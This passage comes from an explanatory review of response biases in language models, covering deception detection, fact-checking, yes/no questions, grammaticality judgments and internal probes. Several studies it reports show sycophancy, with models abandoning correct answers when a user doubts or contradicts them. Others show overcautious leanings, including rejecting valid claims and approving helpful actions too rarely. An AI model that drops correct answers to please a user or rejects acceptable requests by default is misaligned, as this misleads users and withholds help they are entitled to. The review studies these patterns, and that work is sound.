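A model can also be too ready to judge people dishonest. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies with one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model judged 71.7% of people honest when they talked about their feelings towards friends. When it assessed interrogations about cheating, it judged that more than three-quarters of the interviewees had cheated and were lying about it. On interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the mix of honest and lying speakers resembled real life. A general tendency to agree would not explain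 why it believed most people in one setting and accused most in the other. It seems to have treated the interrogation as a reason for suspicion.

### What happens when the user objects

A test for sycophancy needs a user with an opinion, and a study from August 2026 added one to the hotel reviews. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, gave 200 reviews to the six models from Barkett and colleagues' paired comparison, under four conditions:

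| Condition | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| One question, one answer | 60.4% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 58.6% |
| The user says the opposite of the model's answer is true | 54.2% |
| The model lists reasons for and against, then answers again | 56.9% |

When the user contradicted them, the models reversed 15.5–34% of their answers and lost 6.3 points of accuracy on average. This is better evidence of sycophancy than truth-bias is, because the models changed their verdicts after the user stated a view. A model that is right 60% of the time would lose about five points if the user contradicted every answer and it reversed a random quarter of them, so the models seem to have reversed answers with little regard to whether they were right.

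Jittham measures sycophancy differently, by the rise in "truthful" verdicts, which doesn't work when the user contradicts every answer. GPT-4.1 first called 92.5% of the reviews truthful, so the user mostly told it that reviews were deceptive. Deferring to the user should have lowered that share, but the paper reports a rise to 96.5%. The share also rose for every model in the last condition, where the user expressed no view.

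The paper's figures also conflict. It reports that 19.4% of answers changed from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which would mean a loss of about 13 points, not the reported 6.3. Accuracy fell in all six models, so the direction of the result is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, found both excessive doubt and a readiness to back down. In the simplest part of the test, models read short cases and said whether one thing caused another. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted only 40% of the valid causal claims but rejected 96% of the invalid ones, a gap of −56 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap was −40 points and GPT-5.2's was −10. GPT-4-Turbo made no errors. Chang suggests that safety training may teach models to treat rejection as the safe answer, but the study didn't test this.

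In a harder part of the test, the user sometimes argued for the flawed reasoning. This hardly moved most of the models. They were much less stable when the user merely said that the answer might be wrong and asked them to rethink:

| Model | Accuracy before | Correct answers abandoned | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 12.7% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98.0% | 37.9% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 75.2% | 27.3% |
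| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 75.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 20.7% | 87.2% |

Haiku was therefore very sceptical of causal claims and also very quick to give up its verdicts. A general tendency to agree can't easily explain both. The reversals look more like a response to doubt than to the user's opinion, since the models mostly kept their answers when the user argued for a specific wrong one.

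### True and false claims in fact-checking

Judging whether a claim is true, as in fact-checking, is different from judging whether the speaker believes it. People's errors seem to differ between the two tasks. A review of 67 experimental articles, cited in Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026), found that people were worse at recognising true news than false news, the opposite of what we would expect from truth-bias.

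The results for models are also mixed. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 test in which ChatGPT judged 72% of more than 12,000 claims correctly and did better on true claims than on false ones. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for 12,165 yes-no questions that people had typed into Chinese search engines. Excluding questions on which they were uncertain, three language models got more than 77% right when the answer was "yes" and less than 65% when it was "no".

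Liu and colleagues connect this gap with sycophancy and a bias towards affirming. But they also tested search engines, by taking the first result that gave a clear answer, and found a much larger gap: over 88% on "yes" questions and 32–45% on "no" questions. Neither explanation applies to a ranked list of web pages. A likelier reason is that the web has more pages that support a claim than pages that deny it, or that a search for a claim tends to find pages that repeat it. Language models learn from similar text. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) proposes a related explanation, that true claims are more likely than false ones to appear in a model's training data. However, language models also read the search results and labelled them "yes" or "no", so a bias in those models could have inflated the search engines' gap. Their labels matched human ones in 80% of a sample.

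Claims from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact produced the opposite result. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini rated how misleading each claim was. At the cut-off the researchers chose, it identified 92% of the false or mostly false claims but only 52% of the true or mostly true ones, a gap of −40 points. The gap depends on that cut-off, so it doesn't directly show the model's own leaning. The ratings do suggest a leaning towards judging claims misleading, since even true claims averaged 0.73, against 0.91 for false ones. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that sound doubtful, which may make the true ones there unusually hard to recognise.

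Wack and Warren studied a setting closer to everyday use, in which people on X ask its chatbot Grok whether a post is true. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and called 51.4% of them true. Perplexity's search-based model then checked a sample and agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones. If we treat Perplexity's judgments as correct and leave out mixed verdicts, Grok was nearly equally accurate on true posts (about 82%) and false ones (about 83%). This is weaker evidence than a check by people would be, because two models can share the same errors.

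Chatbots also differ from one another when judging the same claims. *Misinformation Detection by AI Chatbots and Humans* compared 15 chatbots with 2,461 people on claims about politics and vaccines. It measured how well they told true claims from false ones separately from how readily they accepted claims. The chatbots were much better than people at telling true from false, but many still had a large bias toward accepting or rejecting claims regardless of whether they were true.

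A model may also recognise a false claim but not object to it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models objected to a false statement less often when it was part of a user's request for information than when the user asked them to verify it. They also objected less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend. A fact-checking score can therefore overstate how often a model will correct the same error in conversation.

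## Yes-no questions with balanced answers

Results on fact-checking depend on which claims the fact-checkers picked and on what the model's training data covered. Some researchers reduce both effects by writing questions in pairs. The two questions differ by a word or two and draw on much the same knowledge, but the answer to one is "yes" and to the other "no".

In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) built two sets like this from existing tests of everyday knowledge. One set has 2,100 questions about the properties of things, such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" and "Does a trolley bask in the sun?" The other has 2,056 questions that follow a sentence of context. For example, the question of whether Chao is helping Yan follows either a statement that Chao is making Yan's job easier or a statement that Chao is making it harder.

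They tested 16 open models from four families: Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo. Half were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and half were instruction-tuned versions of the same models, with further training in following requests. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word, and counted the likelier word as its answer. They then calculated:

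bias = (number of "yes" answers − number of "no" answers) / number of questions

On a balanced set, this bias equals the accuracy gap. The 90/60 model answers "yes" to 90% of the questions where "yes" is correct and to 40% of the others. Overall, 65% of its answers are "yes" and 35% are "no", so its bias is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, the same as its accuracy gap of 0.90 − 0.60.

When the prompt held only the question, all four model families leaned towards "yes" on the iguana questions, but three of the four leaned towards "no" on the Chao questions. When Bhatt and Ivanova added a one-line instruction and two sample answers, MPT went from leaning slightly towards "yes" on the iguana questions to leaning towards "no", and Falcon changed direction on the Chao questions. For any given prompt and question set, all the models in a family leaned the same way.

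The instruction-tuned models were less biased than the base models, by 0.04 to 0.17 on average. This is some evidence against the idea that training a model to be helpful makes it say "yes", although these are small models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones get much more of this training.

Bhatt and Ivanova also draw a conclusion about why people lean towards "yes". The cause might be social pressure, or people might hear "yes" more often than "no". A model that learns from text should pick up a bias caused by word frequency but not one caused by social pressure. The models had no consistent bias, so Bhatt and Ivanova favour the social explanation. This inference depends on the assumption that "yes" follows the same pattern in web text as in the talk people grow up with.

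### Correcting the probabilities

If a model merely favours one word, it should be possible to subtract the preference. Bhatt and Ivanova tried two ways of doing this.

The first assumes that either "yes" or "no" is more likely even before the model is given a question, perhaps because that word was more common in its training text. They gave the model an empty prompt, containing only the marker that opens a text, and recorded the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". They then subtracted these from the log-probabilities on every question. If "yes" is four times as likely as "no" after the empty prompt, it must be more than four times as likely after a question to count as the answer.

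The second correction uses the questions themselves. It relies on the fact that half the right answers are "yes", so an unbiased model should favour neither word on average. Bhatt and Ivanova split the questions into five parts and used four of them to calculate

k = ½ × the average of (log p(yes) − log p(no))

In the fifth part, lowering the score for "yes" by k and raising the score for "no" by k brings the average difference between the two scores to about zero. (The paper's text reverses the two signs, which would double the difference.) The procedure is repeated so that each part is used once as the fifth.

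| Questions and prompt | Empty-prompt correction: change in bias / accuracy | Fitted correction: change in bias / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Iguana, question only | −151% / −13% | −102% / +1% |
| Iguana, with sample answers | −56% / +2% | −93% / +7% |
| Chao, question only | −136% / −6% | −91% / +2% |
| Chao, with sample answers | −208% / −1% | −106% / +5% |

A change of −100% means the bias is gone. The empty-prompt correction overshot in three of the four settings, and in the last it left a slightly larger bias than the original, in the opposite direction. A model's preference on an empty prompt is therefore a poor guide to its preference when it answers a question. In every setting, the fitted correction came within ten percentage points of removing the bias.

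A follow-up, *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026), tested 12 newer models on four balanced yes-no sets and found a moderate leaning towards "no" across all of them. A hundred labelled questions were enough to fit a correction for the leaning. The most dramatic case was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on simple reading comprehension, which got 59% right and gave the same answer to 91% of the questions. These figures imply that it got nearly every question right where that answer was correct, and only about 18% of the others. After the correction it scored 88%, so the leaning had been hiding its ability to tell the cases apart.

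Most gains were far smaller. On the Chao questions, the correction removed most of a 24-point gap for the instruction-tuned version of the same model, but raised its accuracy only from 75% to 75.5%. A leaning toward one answer could still be the cause, because it can produce a wide gap while barely lowering accuracy, as with the 90/60 model.

Bhatt and Ivanova then fitted the correction in one setting and applied it in another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Transfers succeeded in 22% of cases when the set of questions changed, and in only 10% when the prompt format changed or the correction was applied to another model of the same family. The bias seems to be specific to a combination of model, questions and prompt, so it is misleading to treat it as a property of the model alone.

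### Why models say "no"

The early paper *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models, now long out of date, for the human pattern and didn't find it. It reworded opinion-survey questions, such as whether the United States was now more united or more divided, as requests for agreement: "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now ...?" The effect of the rewording had no consistent direction across models, with Llama 2 70B agreeing more often and Llama 2 13B less often.

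Braun thought the wording was at fault, because "no" is an ambiguous reply to "wouldn't you agree". Braun then ran the much larger study of legal texts described in the first section. Its German and Polish results make it harder to accept Braun's interpretation that models have a fixed preference for the word "no". The table compares the number of "no" answers to the plain yes-no question with how often the model chose the second option under the neutral wording.

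| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +190% | +132% | −29% |
| Mistral Small 24B | +203% | +220% | +27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | +144% | +12% | +536% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +31% | −3% | +81% |
| GPT-4o | +70% | −24% | +21% |

Language may not explain the differences, since each language had its own texts and tasks. Braun's questions also don't have balanced answers, so the figures measure a change from one wording to another rather than a gap between two accuracies.

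Other papers have also found a bias towards "no". *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (2024) reported one in yes-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models judged texts to be positive or negative in tone, using "yes" to mean "positive" in one condition and "no" to mean "positive" in another. It found a bias towards the word "no" and a separate bias towards judging texts negative.

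Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, give the best account of when this happens. For each of four models, they first sorted questions by whether the model gave the right answer, gave a wrong one, or responded that it didn't know. They then asked each question both in yes-no form and as a choice between statements A and B. On questions that needed several facts, the models were more accurate when the correct answer was "no", and this gap was consistently smaller in the A-or-B form. The bias towards "no" was strongest where the model lacked the knowledge. Supplying the relevant text or offering an "I don't know" option generally weakened the bias, while step-by-step reasoning tended to strengthen it.

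Missing information doesn't always produce the same gap. It leads a model to approve of the dinner guest, but a model asked whether a certain person directed a film it has no information about will tend to say "no". That default is sensible too, because most guesses about who directed a film are wrong. But a sensible default should stay as strong when the answers change to A and B. The leaning toward "no" shrank, so Song and colleagues are probably right that part of it is a bias toward the word "no".

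### The right tool in the wrong room

The humidifier questions in the first section come from FlipAct, a test that Dong and colleagues designed to hold the required knowledge fixed. Its questions come in groups of four, which combine two tools with two situations:

| | Humidifier (adds 2 steps of moisture) | Industrial dehumidifier (removes 3 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room (−2) | Yes, score +2 | No, score −3 |
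| Dangerously wet room (+3) | No, score −2 | Yes, score +3 |

The evidence score measures how much closer the tool brings the room to normal. If the room is v steps from normal and the tool moves it by m steps, then

score = |v| − |v + m|

For the dehumidifier in the very dry room, the score is |−2| − |−5| = −3, because the room ends up three steps further from normal. The right answer is "yes" whenever the score is above zero. Answering all four questions requires the same facts about the tools, and the right answer for each tool depends only on the state of the room. A model that ignores the room will treat both questions about a humidifier alike.

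The main set has 1,880 questions, half with the answer "yes". For each of 44 open models, Dong and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers at each score:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(score − τ)))

The slope a is the model's sensitivity. The threshold τ ("tau") is the score at which the curve reaches 50%, and should be close to zero. Qwen3-8B has a slope of 0.44 and a threshold of +2.78, so its curve predicts "yes" to 42% of tools that score +2 and to 11% of tools that score −2. Qwen3-32B has a slope of 0.58 and a threshold of +0.14, so its curve predicts 75% and 22%.

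Dong and colleagues reliably estimated the threshold for 21 models that answered without reasoning first. Eighteen of them had a positive threshold, which means they said "yes" too rarely. The median model said "yes" to 47% of the helpful uses and 15% of the harmful ones. It also said "yes" to 40% of slight overshoots, such as an ice bath for someone only slightly hot, where the right answer is "no". Together, these figures give an accuracy gap of roughly −30 points.

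The signs of the thresholds are more reliable than their exact values. The models responded to whether a tool helped, but hardly at all to how much, so the smooth curve fits no better than a single step. In nine of the 21, the share of "yes" answers never reached 50% at any score, so the threshold is where the curve would cross 50% if extended.

Another weakness is that nobody asked people the same questions. Qwen3.5-27B's answer to one, for example, was that a rivet gun was not a wise choice for a joint that was "very loose and coming apart". A careful person might agree, since rivets are hard to undo. But the word "wise" doesn't fully explain the results, because at least 15 of the 16 models retested still approved too rarely with wordings such as "appropriate" or "makes sense".

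As the first section described, reversing the wording showed that four models seemed cautious only because they preferred the word "no". One of them, Qwen3.5-27B, has a threshold for recommending the tool of +3.1 on the standard question and about −3.4 on the reversed ones, which nearly cancel out. Gemma 2 27B was reluctant in both wordings, with thresholds of +2.5 and +3.1. A model called JEV has no word to prefer because it returns a probability, but its threshold was also positive, at +1.35. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) goes further by separating the effects of the answer's wording, its position and the verdict it expresses.

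Reasoning before answering moved the threshold significantly towards zero in four Qwen models. This is hard to reconcile with Song and colleagues' finding that reasoning made models lean further towards "no". The tasks differ, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

### Moving the threshold

If a model's leaning toward one answer is separate from its ability to tell cases apart, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Dong and colleagues tried to do this in two ways.

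The first method was steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it answers. Dong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from that activity whether a model would answer "yes" or "no". They then added a multiple of the classifier's direction to the activity, which pushes the model towards acting. They tested this on When2Call, a benchmark in which the model decides whether to call a software tool. Steering raised Mistral Small 24B's rate of calling the tool from 37% to 55% and lowered its c from +0.39 to −0.13, while its accuracy dropped by three points. Four other models moved the same way, but in two of them the shift was too small or unstable to be strong evidence. Dong and colleagues only considered steering strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value, so sensitivity was stable partly because of this restriction.

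The second way gives better evidence. Four models were trained to imitate their own steered copies (distillation) on half of the FlipAct questions, then tested without steering on the other half.

| Model | Threshold before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +2.33 → −2.11 | 60% → 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.88 → +0.86 | 65% → 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +2.17 → +0.30 | 59% → 61% |
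| Mistral Small 24B | +3.47 → +0.19 | 59% → 62% |

Sensitivity didn't change significantly in any of the models, although the data for Qwen3-8B and Mistral are also consistent with a modest change. When Dong and colleagues instead trained the models on the correct answers, accuracy rose by 17 to 24 points because the models got better at telling helpful uses from harmful ones. Most of the errors on FlipAct therefore came from weak sensitivity, even in models that leaned strongly toward one answer.

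The distilled models had mostly learned to say "yes". Qwen3-8B recommended the tool 30 percentage points more often on the standard questions, but 11 points less often on the reversed ones, where recommending it requires a "no". A greater tendency to recommend the tool would have raised the rate on both kinds of question.

A preference for the word "yes" didn't fully explain the results. On two benchmarks where "yes" isn't a possible answer, distilled versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B became readier to act, more so than versions trained only to favour "yes". Training only to favour "yes" also made Qwen3-8B somewhat readier to call tools, but had no such effect on Gemma. Dong and colleagues conjecture that ordinary fine-tuning on yes-no feedback can do the same. They haven't tested this, but it is one way a preference for a word could become a broader leaning.

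Pushing every model towards action is no remedy, because it lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. When Dong and colleagues chose the direction and strength of the push from 50 labelled examples of each benchmark, only one combination got worse. Where there were answer words, a simple adjustment to their probabilities worked about as well. These results agree with Bhatt and Ivanova's finding that a correction has to fit the task. Thresholds didn't carry over between tasks either, since a model's threshold on FlipAct was almost unrelated to its c on three of four other benchmarks.

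### The lower of the two accuracies

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on what follows from words like "probably", "might" and "must". In one prompt, Savir is probably going to be at a party, and the question is "Is it true that Savir might be at the party?" The correct answer is "yes", but it would be "no" if the question were whether Savir is certain to be there. The test also includes reversed questions, which begin with "Is it false that" or a similar phrase.

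Hasan and colleagues report a score they call the competence floor. It is the lower of two accuracies, one for questions where "yes" is right and one for questions where "no" is right. A model that always says "yes" scores 0, a coin scores 0.5, and the 90/60 model would score 0.6. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5. Fifteen leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no", as this selection shows:

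| Model | % right when "yes" is correct | % right when "no" is correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 95 | 22 | +73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 64 | +10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67 | 87 | −20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57 | 82 | −25 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46 | 80 | −34 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27 | 84 | −57 |

The low floors of the stronger models are partly due to how the questions are worded. Given that Savir *might* be at the party, is it false that he will *probably* be there? The benchmark counts "yes" as correct, but the premise doesn't settle whether he will probably be there, so "no" is at least as good an answer. Opus 4.7 got only 25% right on reversed questions about invalid inferences, against 76–89% on the other three kinds. Gemma 4 31B scored 100% when asked whether it was valid or invalid to draw the conclusion, a wording that avoids the problem. Average accuracy was also low, at 29%,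 on "Does it not follow that ...?", probably because people often use such questions to invite agreement.

On the plain questions alone, models still leaned in both directions. Seventeen did better where "yes" was right and 12 where "no" was right. Opus 4.7's gap changes from −25 points to +2, while GPT-5.4-mini's is still −22. DeepSeek-R1 32B clearly tended to say "yes" whatever the question. It did so for about nine in ten of the reversed questions and most of the plain ones, though Hasan and colleagues had switched off the reasoning it was built to use.

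A general tendency to say "yes" should be easy to see in tests like these, where the cases are balanced and no user gives an opinion. Some models show it, but others tend to say "no", and changing the prompt can reverse a model's tendency. Better performance on acceptable cases is therefore not evidence of affirmation bias or yes-bias until someone has measured that model's tendency on those questions with that prompt. These tests don't measure leniency, because a question about an iguana doesn't ask the model to judge anyone's conduct or work. A model that says "no" too often about facts could still be too ready to approve of what people do.

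## Ungrammatical sentences, and whether models know more than they answer

A model that accepts an ungrammatical sentence may not have learned the rule, or it may have learned the rule but fail to apply it when it answers. Linguists have argued about this since 2023, mainly about how to measure what a model has learned without relying on its answers.

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested three early OpenAI models on 80 English sentences. The sentences covered eight points of grammar, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical examples of each. "Gary still perhaps drives to work", for instance, counted as ungrammatical because of the order of its adverbs. Each model answered the question "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times per sentence. The published accuracies and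 shares of "yes" answers imply these results:

| Model | Answered "yes" | % right on grammatical / ungrammatical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 60% | 69 / 49 | +20 |
| davinci3 | 89% | 95 / 17 | +78 |
| ChatGPT | 75% | 82 / 32 | +50 |

The three models were about equally bad at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones (d' between 0.45 and 0.64). Their thresholds differed much more (c was −0.26 for davinci2 and −1.30 for davinci3). Eighty native speakers who judged the same sentences did about as well as the models on the grammatical ones and far better on the ungrammatical ones.

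The models also changed their answer from one repetition to the next about a fifth of the time. Counting only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence raises the overall share of "yes" from 75% to 85%, so this random variation had made the tendency to answer "yes" look weaker than it is.

Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the rules. They guessed that the models leaned toward "yes" as a default when unsure, or because they had seen far more grammatical than ungrammatical text in training.

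### Comparing two sentences

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected that the question tests both whether a model knows the grammar and whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means. People can speak a language well without being able to explain its rules, and the same might be true of models.

Hu and colleagues therefore looked at probabilities instead of answers. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. They compared the probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair, which differ only in the grammar being tested, such as "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

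This comparison needs no threshold. A model that judges one sentence at a time can approve both members of a pair, but only one of them can be the more probable. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. In signal detection theory, a judge who picks the better of two cases is right with probability

P(correct choice) = Φ(d' / √2)

where Φ reverses the function z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The 90/60 model, with its d' of 1.53, would choose correctly 86% of the time, however lenient it was about single cases.

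On minimal pairs, davinci2 and davinci3 scored at or near 100% on every point of grammar except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. People had also done badly on those sentences, judging 47% correctly. Removing a response bias can't explain the near-perfect scores, because a judge with a d' of 0.5 would choose the right sentence only about 64% of the time. Either the sentence probabilities contain information about grammar that the models' answers lacked, or the pairs made the task easier.

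Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al.*, argued for the second explanation. People can judge a sentence without seeing its counterpart, so a fair test should require models to do the same. If probability reflects grammar, some cut-off should separate the grammatical sentences from the others. The best cut-off they found classified 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about the same accuracy as the models' answers.

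In a later paper, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explained why no such cut-off should be expected. The probability of a sentence depends on how likely anyone is to express its message as well as on its grammar. GPT-2, an early model, finds "The moons emerge" less probable than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", since people rarely write about several moons. In simplified form:

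log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(message)

log P(ungrammatical twin) ≈ log P(message) + log ε + k

Here ε is the small chance of a grammatical slip, and k is roughly constant. Subtracting one line from the other cancels the message term and leaves only the penalty for the slip. When the sentences are unrelated, their message terms differ, possibly by more than that penalty.

In tests of this account on English sentences, GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% of minimal pairs. When the researchers pooled all the sentences, a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after they adjusted the scores for length and word frequency.

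The theory answers the objection about the cut-off, but Leivada and colleagues are still right that comparing pairs of sentences doesn't show that a model can judge a single one. The comparison does show that davinci3 was sensitive to most of the rules whose violations it approved, so ignorance of those rules is a poor explanation for its 78-point gap. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Rathkopf and Millière use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of ignoring other factors that can make a competent model perform badly.

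### Changing the answer, and checking the labels

In their 2024 reply, Hu and colleagues also tested the leaning more directly. Dentella and colleagues had asked people to press C for correct or N for not correct, but had let the models reply freely. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the people, the leaning disappeared in davinci3 but not in davinci2. Changing the answer words removes yes-bias but not affirmation bias, so the davinci3 result points to a preference for the word "yes", although the new prompt also spelled out both options.

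Both davinci models still scored near chance with these instructions, so removing davinci3's leaning did not make it a good judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people. Leivada and colleagues objected to the scoring because it counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer of C. In that reply, the model seems to be continuing the text instead of answering the question, which is another way an answer can fail to show what a model knows.

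People also disagree about whether some of the sentences are ungrammatical. In the original human data, 43% of participants accepted sentences like the one about Gary. Others accepted "themselves" for a single person, which the test counts as an error. Disputed labels can make a tolerant judge look biased, but they can't explain why people did so much better than the models on the same sentences and labels.

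Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, asked 120 people to rate seven other disputed sentences, from a later paper by Dentella and others, on a scale from 1 to 7. The text reports that people disagreed with the linguists' label on six of the seven. By the published averages it was five, because one sentence that linguists call ungrammatical scored 3.76, just below the midpoint of 4. The disagreements ran in both directions:

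| Sentence | Linguists' label | People's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| "Dogs dogs dog dogs." | Grammatical | 2.08 |
| "Fish fishermen catch eat worms." | Grammatical | 2.19 |
| "The key to the drawers are on the table." | Ungrammatical | 4.71 |
| "More people have been to Russia than I have." | Ungrammatical | 4.85 |

GPT-4o rated newly written sentences of the same kinds. Under the ordinary instructions, it gave the counterpart of the "dogs" sentence a 2. When the researchers asked for the ratings professional linguists would give, it gave that counterpart a 7, and its ratings matched five of the seven labels. The model could apply either standard, so a low score under the ordinary instructions would not have shown that it lacked the linguists' rule.

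### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers can also look for a verdict inside a model. Each of the model's layers turns every word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers train it on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and then test it on new ones. They keep the probe simple because a more flexible classifier could succeed by finding complicated patterns that correspond to no clear feature of the model (*The Knowing-Saying Gap*, 2026).

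Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, used probes on a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The task was to judge whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a list of premises. Half of the conclusions were valid and half had been made invalid by a single change, but the model answered "yes" every time.

But a probe ranked a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time. The difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" ranked them correctly 89% of the time, so those scores still held most of the information needed to tell valid from invalid conclusions. However, the score for "yes" was always higher. Fitting a single threshold to the difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and so did putting four worked examples in the prompt. The version of the model without assistant training already answered "yes"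 almost every time, so training on human preferences had not created this tendency.

The same model answered "yes" to every question in a second task, about where an ant would end up after a series of moves. On the longer routes, the probe ranked true answers above false ones only 58% of the time, and the model's own scores did so 54% of the time, so the model had little knowledge that its answers didn't show. Its answers looked the same in both tasks, but the problem in the first was a misplaced threshold, while the model mostly couldn't do the second.

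Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for uninformative answers:

| Verdict readable by a probe? | Verdict present in the yes-no scores? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The threshold is in the wrong place |
| Yes | No | The answer doesn't use what the model represents |
| No | No | There is no verdict for a probe to find |

Even if a probe can read a verdict from a model, the model may not have reached it by sound reasoning. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still scored 82%, because many of the incorrect conclusions sounded implausible by themselves. On conclusions that used the same words in different roles, it scored 92% with the premises but 59% without them.

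### Negated statements

Laubrock studied the case in the second row of that table in six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and compared each with its post-trained (instruction-tuned) version. In one test, the models had to answer "True" or "False" to 748 pairs of negated statements about cities, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true.

In the table, d' measures how well either the probe or the model's graded preference for "True" over "False" orders the statements. The maximum is 4.54, and chance is 0.

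| Model | Probe: before / after post-training | Answers: before / after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 / 4.54 | 0.80 / 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 / 4.54 | −0.88 / 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 / 4.34 | 0.06 / 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 / 4.54 | 1.97 / 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 / 4.31 | 4.54 / 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 / 4.54 | 4.54 / 4.54 |

A probe could distinguish true from false in every model with a score at or near the maximum, but the answers of four base models reflected little of this information. Post-training corrected these answers. The evidence from the two Gemma models is weaker because their base versions gave most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False".

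The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to nearly everything, so they were biased against agreement. But that bias doesn't explain why Apertus had a negative d'. Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and tested it on negated ones, where it ranked false statements above true ones. The probe had apparently learned to detect whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". Apertus's answers may have followed the same signal, though Laubrock didn't check this for individual statements.

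Statements about miscellaneous facts gave a different result. The OLMo 2 base model's answers had a d' of 1.79, close to the probe's 2.15, and post-training hardly changed them. The model's knowledge was the main limit on these answers, so using that knowledge better could have improved them only a little.

A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. Laubrock therefore copied internal states from the fine-tuned Apertus into its base version. Replacing only the mid-network states at the positions after the statement raised the d' of the answers from −0.87 to 4.15. In OLMo 2, much of the improvement first appeared in the states of the statement itself, so post-training had also changed how that model represented negation.

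### Judging authorship backwards

Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged whether a German text was written by a human or an AI, lowering the d' of their answers by 0.34 on average. The d' fell in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version, although the average change was small in two of the six model families. The models' answers were often near or below chance, even though probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d' of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper passages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. Simple word counts worked about as well as the probes.

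After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d' of −1.01 on the newspaper passages. If we pair a random AI text with a random human one, the model preferred the label "AI" more strongly for the AI text only about 24% of the time. As the first section noted, a leaning can't produce sensitivity below chance. Suppose that a model's preference for "AI" is −1.0 for an AI text and −0.4 for a human text, and that it answers "AI" whenever the number is above zero:

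| Added to both scores | AI text | Human text | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −0.4 | "Human" for both |
| 0.7 | −0.3 | +0.3 | Both wrong |
| 2 | +1.0 | +1.6 | "AI" for both |

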